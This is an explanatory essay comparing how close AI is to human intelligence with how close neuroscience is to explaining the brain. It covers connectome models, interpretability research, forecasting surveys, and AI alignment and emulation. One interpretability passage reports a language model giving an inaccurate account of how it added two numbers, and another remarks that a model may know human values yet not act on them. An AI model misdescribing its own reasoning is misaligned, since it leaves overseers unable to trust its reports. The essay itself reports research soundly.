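Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model by giving every neuron the same simple rule. Each neuron has a voltage that rises when it receives an excitatory pulse and then leaks back towards a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Suppose each pulse adds 3 millivolts, the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, and half of any voltage above rest leaks away every 14 milliseconds. Three pulses at once would add 9 millivolts and make the neuron fire, but if they came 14 milliseconds apart, the voltage would reach 3, then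 4.5, then 5.25 millivolts above rest, which is too low for the neuron to fire.

When Shiu's team stimulated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts became active. Stimulating touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae activated neurons for grooming. Real flies respond in the same way. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled vision. They kept the measured wiring of 64 types of neuron, set the unknown properties by training the model to detect motion, and used it to predict how the real neurons respond.

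These models offer partial explanations, since researchers can use them to trace which neurons carry a signal from the taste of sugar to the mouthparts. But The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reported that most published models had predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings.

### Claims of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. According to Carboncopies, a brain-emulation organisation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* contrasted Eon's approach with earlier projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data.

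Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. The company joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's vision model to a published simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and steers the body using a few of the brain's output neurons, including some that control turning and one that controls speed. A real fly has more than 1,000 such output neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the rest of the nervous system.

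The gait of Eon's fly came from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. The program also simulated vision, but this had little effect on the fly's behavior. The model largely lacked learning and internal states such as hunger.

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that a simulated body's ability to walk is weak evidence that the model controlling it reproduces the animal's brain. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, using reinforcement learning to train a network that turned the worm's signals into leg movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that this combination walked too, although worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network connected this way might do the same. Shiu, now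 Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's model was not a full copy of a fly.

More demonstrations followed in September 2026, after the release of a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined videos of fly brains apparently playing computer games. The creator of the demonstration using *Beat Saber*, a rhythm game, said that the system had learned a single track too closely, made little use of vision and could not play other tracks. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

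Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggested testing, as a control, whether a randomly connected network can produce the same behaviour. If it can, the behaviour is not evidence that the model has captured how a fly's brain works.

### Mice and people

In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published its map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. The team had already recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same animal, so researchers could compare what neurons respond to with how they connect. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close their branches come. This is a general rule about the wiring of the cortex, but it doesn't explain how a mouse recognises what it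 sees.

Schons puts the cost of the MICrONS data at $100 million. With current methods, a connectome of a whole mouse brain would cost an estimated $7 billion to $21 billion, mostly because people have to correct the software's mistakes. He thinks better software could reduce that to less than $50 million.

Recording the activity of a whole mouse brain is probably decades away. The largest recordings cover about 1 million neurons, with up to 10 images a second. Recording all 70 million at 200 images a second would require about 1,400 times as much data. The amount researchers can record has grown about fivefold per decade, and at that rate, reaching that level would take another 45 years. Schons therefore suggests training a program to predict activity from detailed images of brain tissue, but he calls this speculative and unproven.

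A map of a human brain detailed enough to trace every neuron would take up about a billion terabytes. Jianfeng Feng and colleagues have simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,012 graphics processors. Five minutes of simulated activity took about ten hours to run. The team based the connections on a scan of Feng's own brain, but such scans can't show individual connections. The simulated brain scans correlated only moderately with real ones, and the simulation does not come close to reproducing what a person can do.

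### Predicting without explaining

Some models predict brain activity or behaviour well without copying the brain in detail. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues published a network that predicts the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. They trained it on recordings from several mice watching videos. With a little data from a new mouse, it could also predict how that mouse's neurons responded, even to moving patterns and visual noise that were not in the original training data.

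Such a network is useful for experiments that would take too long in a live animal. Ding's team, for example, used one to work out which features each neuron responds to. But a neuroscientist who wants to know how those responses arise now has two complicated systems to explain, the cortex and the network.

Marcel Binz and colleagues did something similar for human choices with Centaur, a language model they trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur was better than specialised psychological models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data.

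Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's choices by thinking as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an instruction to always give one particular answer. In some of these tests, Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may have relied on regularities in the sequence of choices that have little to do with how people understand the task.

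Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a simple model of how people choose between products. They examined the choices that Centaur predicted but the simple model did not, and revised the simple model until it predicted choices about as well as Centaur while remaining easy to understand. Researchers can therefore use a model that can't itself explain behaviour to find what their explanations leave out.

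Good predictions can also hide a completely wrong account of a system. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares AI models of the brain with epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used for over a thousand years to predict where planets would appear. It also describes a transformer that learned to predict simulated orbits without discovering the laws behind them. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as:

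force = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested such a transformer in 2025. The formulas that best described its predictions of force looked nothing like this one, and they differed from one set of solar systems to another.

A model of neurons can also predict well without resembling the system that produced the data. Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* describes a 2020 study in which Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin fitted flexible models to artificial data whose source they knew exactly. Some of the models that predicted best were among the least like that source. Engel and Genkin proposed fitting models to separate samples of the data and trusting only the features that reappear, since accidental features should differ between samples.

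Cowley and colleagues reduced this problem by making the model much smaller. They first used a large group of networks to predict how neurons in the macaque visual area V4 respond to pictures. For each neuron, they then trained a separate small network to imitate the group's predictions, and removed parts that made little difference. The small networks had about 5,000 times fewer weights and were almost as accurate. The team tested them by using them to design new pictures and recording how real V4 neurons responded.

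The networks were now small enough to inspect. Networks for different neurons began with similar filters, which detect simple patterns such as edges, and differed mainly in how they combined the results. The team worked out how one of them detected dots. This explanation is a specific hypothesis about V4, which researchers still have to test in the animal because other circuits might give the same responses. The work also shows that a model can become easier to explain without becoming much worse at predicting.

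Researchers disagree about how far neuroscience should pursue prediction for its own sake. In 2026 The Transmitter asked eight experts about this, and observed that neuroscience and machine learning seem to be swapping goals. Neuroscientists increasingly build models to predict data, while machine-learning researchers look for the causes of what their networks do.

### What researchers can trace in a language model

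Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations a trained network performs. It has produced nearly complete explanations of the small networks that learned to add numbers on a clock, but its results for large language models are much more limited.

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, responds to a particular text. It has three main steps:

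1. Train a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature might respond to a particular city or to numbers that end in 6.
2. For one text, calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the next word, and draw the result as a diagram.
3. Test the diagram by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

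For the sum 36 + 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it described the method schools teach, carrying the 1 to the next column. The model had apparently learned to add and, separately, learned how people explain addition.

The researchers also found that the model plans ahead when it writes rhymes. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the team suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

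The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and in those cases it captured only a fraction of the model's computation. It also left out how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. Analysing a text of a few dozen words could take hours. More recent work lets researchers find more, but the J-space, for example, accounts for only a small part of a model's activity.

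Nobody can give a single figure for how much of a language model remains unexplained, because the share depends on the measure. A feature can account for little of the model's activity yet strongly affect an answer. Simon and colleagues also point out that interpretability researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a mechanistic description. By any of the measures above, though, most of what happens inside a large model is still unexplained.

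### A theory of deep learning

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning (learning in networks with many layers) is beginning to emerge. They accept that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error. But they think the main obstacle to a theory is complexity, since researchers already know the equations that govern training.

They want a theory that resembles physics. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule, and they hope to predict a network's overall behaviour without following every weight. One success concerns η, the step size in training. Researchers used to search for the best value each time they made a network wider. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how it should change with width:

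η = η₀ × width^*c*

Researchers can find η₀ by testing a small network, and the theory gives *c*. For most weights in a network trained with a commonly used method, *c* is −1, so a network that is ten times wider needs steps a tenth as large. Developers can therefore choose the step size on a cheap model and scale it for an expensive one. But the theory describes what happens as width approaches infinity, and it doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well for the networks people build.

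Other regularities have no accepted explanation. For example, researchers found the exponents in the formula for a language model's error by fitting measurements. Predicting such numbers is one of ten open problems that Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve within a decade.

Researchers have looked for a theory for decades without success, but Simon and colleagues reply that the large networks that show these regularities are recent. Language models are far more complicated than anything theorists can fully analyse, but they argue that a theory of some parts can already be useful, as the rule for step sizes shows. To the objection that AI will understand itself before people do, they answer that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI.

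Their case for a general theory of how networks learn is convincing. It gives less reason to expect an explanation of what any particular network has learned, which they mostly leave to interpretability. They compare learning theory to physics and interpretability to biology, and physics alone doesn't explain how a liver makes urea. Similarly, a complete theory of training might predict how accurate a language model will be without explaining how it plans a rhyme.

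### Why networks are easier to study than brains

Researchers can read the activity of every unit in a network, change any weight, run exactly the same input again, and retrain the network with one condition changed. Neuroscientists can record only a small share of the neurons in a mammal's brain, and the brain may change between one viewing of a picture and the next.

Jonas and Kording had the same complete access to their chip, and the standard analyses still failed. Access is most useful when researchers have a particular mechanism to test, as in the experiment that suppressed the features for "rabbit". It also lets researchers reject wrong ideas much faster, so they may well explain large networks before they explain human brains.

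How much explaining a trained network would help neuroscience depends on whether the universality claim is true. If brains and networks use the same algorithms, every algorithm researchers find in a network is a plausible guess about the brain, which would leave neuroscientists far fewer possibilities to consider. If they only solve the same problems, using different algorithms, people could fully explain a machine that matches human thinking and still not know how their own thinking works.

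## Forecasts of which comes first, and what the order would change

Forecasts that directly compare the two are hard to find, because researchers have asked AI experts for decades when machines will match people but have rarely asked neuroscientists when anyone will be able to explain human thinking. The closest substitute is a survey in which neuroscientists estimated when someone will achieve whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a particular brain.

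### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Most of the questions were about how brains store memories, but one asked by which year someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that it would have happened. These were the median answers:

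| | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents had to round their answers to a list of years that increased in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". The median of 2125 for a human could therefore represent any year from about 2110 to 2137.

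The ranges in the table show how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed. They disagreed a lot on a related question, how likely it was that a perfectly preserved dead brain would hold enough information to decode some of its memories. Many answered around 10% and many others around 75%. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation could in theory be made from such a brain, or 62% if scientists had also recorded from its cells while the animal was alive.

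The team invited 305 researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and 4,125 people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. It offered them gift cards, but only 12% of the first group and 7% of the second replied. People enthusiastic about emulation may have been more willing to answer, although the invitation mentioned only memory. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclosed in the preprint that the study's funding came from CryoDAO, which supports research on preserving bodies and organs by cooling, and that two of the three authors work for organisations that preserve brains or bodies.

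Some specialists expect earlier dates. Schons, who helped write the 2025 report on brain emulation, guessed that the first human emulation might come in the late 2040s if researchers first succeed with a much smaller brain. He added that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

### What AI forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional who is better than about 90% of their colleagues. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert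 expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. To include it, we need the year when the overall probability reaches 50%:

0.8 × *p* = 0.5, so *p* = 0.625

Here *p* is the probability conditional on agreement coming before 2100. It is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it should reach 62.5% about halfway between those years, in 2057 or 2058. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

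AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a broader group, people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts asked them about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers expected an even chance of this by 2042. But when asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, they gave 2098. The two descriptions sound almost equivalent, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart.

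*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this sensitivity to wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Another is that optimists about AI may be more likely to work in the field and therefore to be surveyed. The AI Impacts survey may also have the opposite bias. Only 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio notes that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less. The respondents also answered in December 2024, before nearly two years of rapid progress.

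Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect machines sooner. In July 2026, their median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the site's definition is too strict because it requires skill in robotics, and too loose because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific insights. The site also seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

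The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has forecast some of the earliest dates. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027, though this was one plausible path and not everyone involved held it as their median forecast. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), the project's researchers Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months.

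The next table subtracts each median from 2125, the neuroscientists' median for a human emulation.

| Forecast | Median | Years before human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 2032 | 93 |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2042 | 83 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | 78 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | 75 |
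| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2098 | 27 |

Machines come first in every row. This holds for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts even after allowing for uncertainty. Their answers imply about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), while the typical neuroscientist gave human emulation only a 10% chance by 2075.

### Why the gap is only a rough guide

These forecasts came from different people answering different questions. The definition of AGI alone can move its estimated arrival by decades, or even into the past. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

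A bigger problem is that emulating a brain isn't the same as understanding one. Engineers might copy a brain before anyone can explain how it thinks, in which case understanding would come after 2125. Or neuroscientists might work out the brain's main algorithms decades before anyone can scan 86 billion neurons, and understanding would come earlier. The survey therefore doesn't put an upper or lower limit on when humans will understand the brain.

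The two sets of dates also depend on each other. If AGI arrives in 2050, it will probably do neuroscience, so human emulation could follow long before 2125. The surveyed neuroscientists weren't asked to assume anything about AI. The gap between the medians probably overstates the wait between AGI and human emulation, even if the order is right.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Forecasts in neuroscience have failed too. In 2009 Henry Markram, who was simulating part of a rat's cortex, said that a working model of a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union funded the Human Brain Project, which he helped found, from 2013 to 2023, but it ended without such a model.

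More recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress instead. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR estimated this length at 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, about twice the best figure when the survey began.

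AI Impacts' dates have also moved earlier. Portfolio gives the median for high-level machine intelligence as 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the latest, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the largest change, 13 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier, because they would already have allowed for any change they could foresee. Repeated moves to earlier dates suggest that these researchers had been too cautious, although four surveys are a small sample.

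In an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 researchers which approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs. Respondents could choose several. About 48% chose cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks, 36% large datasets and 29% whole brain emulation. Among respondents from a conference on AGI, 46% chose emulation, but none of the most-cited AI researchers who replied did.

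Neural networks and large datasets have since produced most of the progress. Cognitive science, the respondents' favourite, has contributed much less, at least directly. The respondents were more accurate about how hard emulation would be than about how useful studying the mind would be. This is a reason to be careful with current opinions about what AI still needs.

### What ignorance of the brain implies about AI

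People sometimes argue that AGI must be far away because nobody understands the brain. A simple calculation can show that the strength of this argument depends on whether engineers need that understanding to build AGI.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within 20 years. If engineers need a theory of thinking first, neuroscience should look more advanced in a world where AGI is close. Say there is a 30% chance of today's level of ignorance if AGI is close, and a 90% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster should now believe that AGI is close with probability:

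(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

If engineers don't need the theory, today's ignorance is equally likely in both worlds, say 90% in each. The same formula then gives 0.5, so the ignorance isn't evidence for either one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, made a similar case in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He argued that the complexity and mystery of birds were a poor guide to when people would build aeroplanes, and that the availability of light, powerful engines was a much better one. He thought computing power might play the same part in AI.

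Byrnes uses the distinction to explain why he and many neuroscientists give such different dates. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he agrees that explaining every calculation in the brain could take centuries, but he expects people to learn enough to build AGI within a few decades. He admits this is a gut feeling without much justification.

Ignorance of the brain still matters where engineers have tried other approaches and failed. For instance, if machines remained much worse than people at learning from a few examples, and nobody knew how the brain does it, that would be a reason to expect machine intelligence to take longer.

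### AI as an instrument of neuroscience

If machines become intelligent before humans understand their own intelligence, neuroscientists will be able to use them in their research. They already use language models to predict the results of experiments. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues took abstracts of recent papers and made a second version of each with a different result, for example by changing an increase in a brain region's activity to a decrease. They kept the background and methods the same, and asked language models and human experts to pick the real version.

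The team didn't ask the language models for an opinion. They calculated how surprising each model found each version:

average surprise = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(token)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the abstract, and *P*(token) is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. The version with the lower average counted as the model's choice. If a model gives "increased" a probability of 0.3 and "decreased" 0.1, and the rest of the text is equally probable in both versions, the version with "increased" has the lower average and counts as the model's choice.

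The models were right 81% of the time on average, while 171 neuroscientists were right 63% of the time. Those who rated themselves most expert on a topic reached only 66%. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the results, so they were using the background and methods as well. The team found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. But the models might have gained some advantage because edited sentences read less naturally, and choosing between two results is easier than predicting one from scratch.

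Luo, Michael Ramscar and Love then trained small language models on neuroscience papers with the text reversed letter by letter. These models did about as well as those trained on normal text, and both kinds beat the experts. People can't learn language from reversed text, so a model can be good at predicting neuroscience without processing language as people do. AI can therefore be useful for studying the brain even if the universality claim is false.

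Other systems carry out parts of the research themselves. In 2025 Eser Aygün and colleagues at Google described a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a scientific program and keeps the versions that score best. One of its tasks was to predict the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, and its programs generally did better than the models that researchers had written. Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues used a similar method to model how people, rats and fruit flies choose between options that give rewards at different rates. It produced short programs that predicted the choices better than the best existing models. Researchers can read these programs and test each one as a possible explanation of the choices.

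Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad aim, then spends up to 12 hours reading papers, writing code to analyse the data and producing a report. In one case, it analysed maps of neurons from several species and concluded that the number of connections per neuron follows a log-normal distribution, in which most neurons have few connections and a few have very many. Human researchers had already reached the same conclusion in a paper that Kosmos did not read during its work. Independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in a sample of its reports to be accurate, but only 58% of the statements that interpreted results.

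These systems worked on data that people had already collected. Better AI could remove some of the other obstacles too. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the software's mistakes in one map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, correcting a map of a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, which is too long to do by hand. Experiments on living tissue are harder to speed up. A mouse takes weeks to learn some tasks, and a more intelligent experimenter can't make it learn much faster.

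### What an explained machine would tell us about the brain

Suppose engineers build a machine that thinks as well as people do, and researchers then work out how it does so. If brains use the same algorithms, neuroscientists will know what to look for, but finding it could still take a long time.

Neuroscientists have compared temporal-difference learning with recordings from dopamine neurons since the 1990s, yet they still disagree about whether those neurons use it. Knowing the right algorithm doesn't show where in the brain it runs or how cells carry it out. Understanding the whole brain would mean checking many algorithms, though AI could help.

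If brains and machines share only the problems they solve, neuroscientists would still have to discover how the brain solves them. They would have good reason to, because doctors who treat depression or Alzheimer's disease need to know how human brains work, however well machines think.

The answer may also differ between parts of the brain. In the discussion under *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes says he expects a small patch of human cortex to do much the same calculation as a patch of rat cortex, or a similar bundle of cells in a bird or lizard. But he thinks people have many innate social instincts that rats lack, and that these depend on other parts of the brain. If he is right, the universality claim could be true of learning but not of motives, and an explanation of a machine that reveals a lot about how people learn would reveal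 little about what they want.

### Why social instincts matter for safety

This possibility worries Byrnes because of its consequences for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He argues that engineers can build AGI without understanding human social instincts, but that understanding them would help a great deal to make it safe. He also expects these instincts to be harder to work out than the cortex's learning procedure. Engineers could therefore have a machine that learns as people do long before they know what makes people care about one another.

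A learning procedure doesn't determine what a learner values. In temporal-difference learning, for example, the same equation works whether the reward comes from juice, money or another person's happiness. Human brains seem to have circuits that make some social events rewarding, such as winning the approval of someone we admire. A machine with a human-like learning procedure but a different source of reward might be as capable as a human yet indifferent to people. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes published a hypothesis about how the human circuits work, but he presented it as a sketch.

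The worry applies most directly to machines that learn mainly from reward. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, which contains much about kindness and fairness, and developers then train them to behave well. They may not need a copy of the human circuits, just as engineers didn't need the lobster's neurons to produce a rhythm. But a rhythm is easy to check, while developers can't test how a model would behave in situations they haven't thought of, and a model that knows what people value may not act on it. Byrnes is right that machines coming first could create a safety problem, but it is less clear that neuroscience is the best way to solve it.

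### Whether emulation could arrive in time

Some researchers have suggested emulating the brains of trustworthy people. If engineers could do this, the copies would have human values from the start, and could run in large numbers to supervise AI or replace it in sensitive work. This would help with the transition to AGI only if the emulations arrived early enough, and on most current forecasts they won't.

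AGI could speed up the work, but some steps would still take time. Even if it arrived tomorrow and did all the analysis, laboratories would need to grow neurons and measure how experience changes them, which might take 3 to 12 months. They would then have to scan and emulate at least one mouse to check the method, which might take 2 to 4 months. Scanning a human brain, which would destroy it, might take another 2 to 4 months. Each step depends on the one before, so the total would be 7 to 20 months even if nothing went wrong.

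Emulating a human brain would be expensive. One emulation might need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to store the state of its connections. At $2 an hour per chip, that is $40,000 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human thinking would cost $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for an hour of an experienced professional's time. The same chips could run well over a thousand copies of a large AI model.

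Accuracy is another difficulty. Common drugs can change mood and memory by slightly altering brain chemistry. Similarly, a model that got the rules of learning slightly wrong might produce someone who seemed normal for a few minutes but gradually became a different person. Supervisors would have to rule this out before trusting an emulation, and testing how a personality develops takes time.

These estimates are very rough, especially the time needed to learn how neurons change. But emulation would be useful in the transition only if several of them were much too pessimistic, or if governments held back AI long enough for emulation to catch up.

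### If AI stalled and neuroscience led

AI progress could stall for technical reasons. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll, 52% of the researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% thought current methods were enough. Progress could also stall because people chose to slow it. Almost 40% of the researchers wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems.

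A stall in AI progress wouldn't by itself refute the claim that machines will come first, because neuroscientists would still have to explain human thinking before AI engineers recovered. They would still face their own bottlenecks, and without better AI tools to help. But they could keep using existing tools, and governments and companies might move money and talented people from AI to brain research. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation, so even a small shift could make a large difference to that field.

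If neuroscientists then discovered how people think, and engineers used the discovery to build AGI, the theory would have come before the machine, as it did with the nuclear reactor but not the steam engine. Deutsch would be right, at least in practice, that the theory had to come first. The universality claim would remain open, because copying the brain's algorithm would show only that it works in a machine, not that machines would have arrived at it without the copying.

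Byrnes's argument gives a reason to doubt that this order would be safer, even if people understood the machine before they switched it on. Neuroscientists might explain the cortex's learning procedure first, and engineers could build AGI from it before anyone understood the social instincts. The order of discoveries within neuroscience could then matter more for safety than whether neuroscience or AI led. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes therefore favoured mapping the brain's wiring, partly because he expected the maps to be especially useful for understanding the innate circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem.
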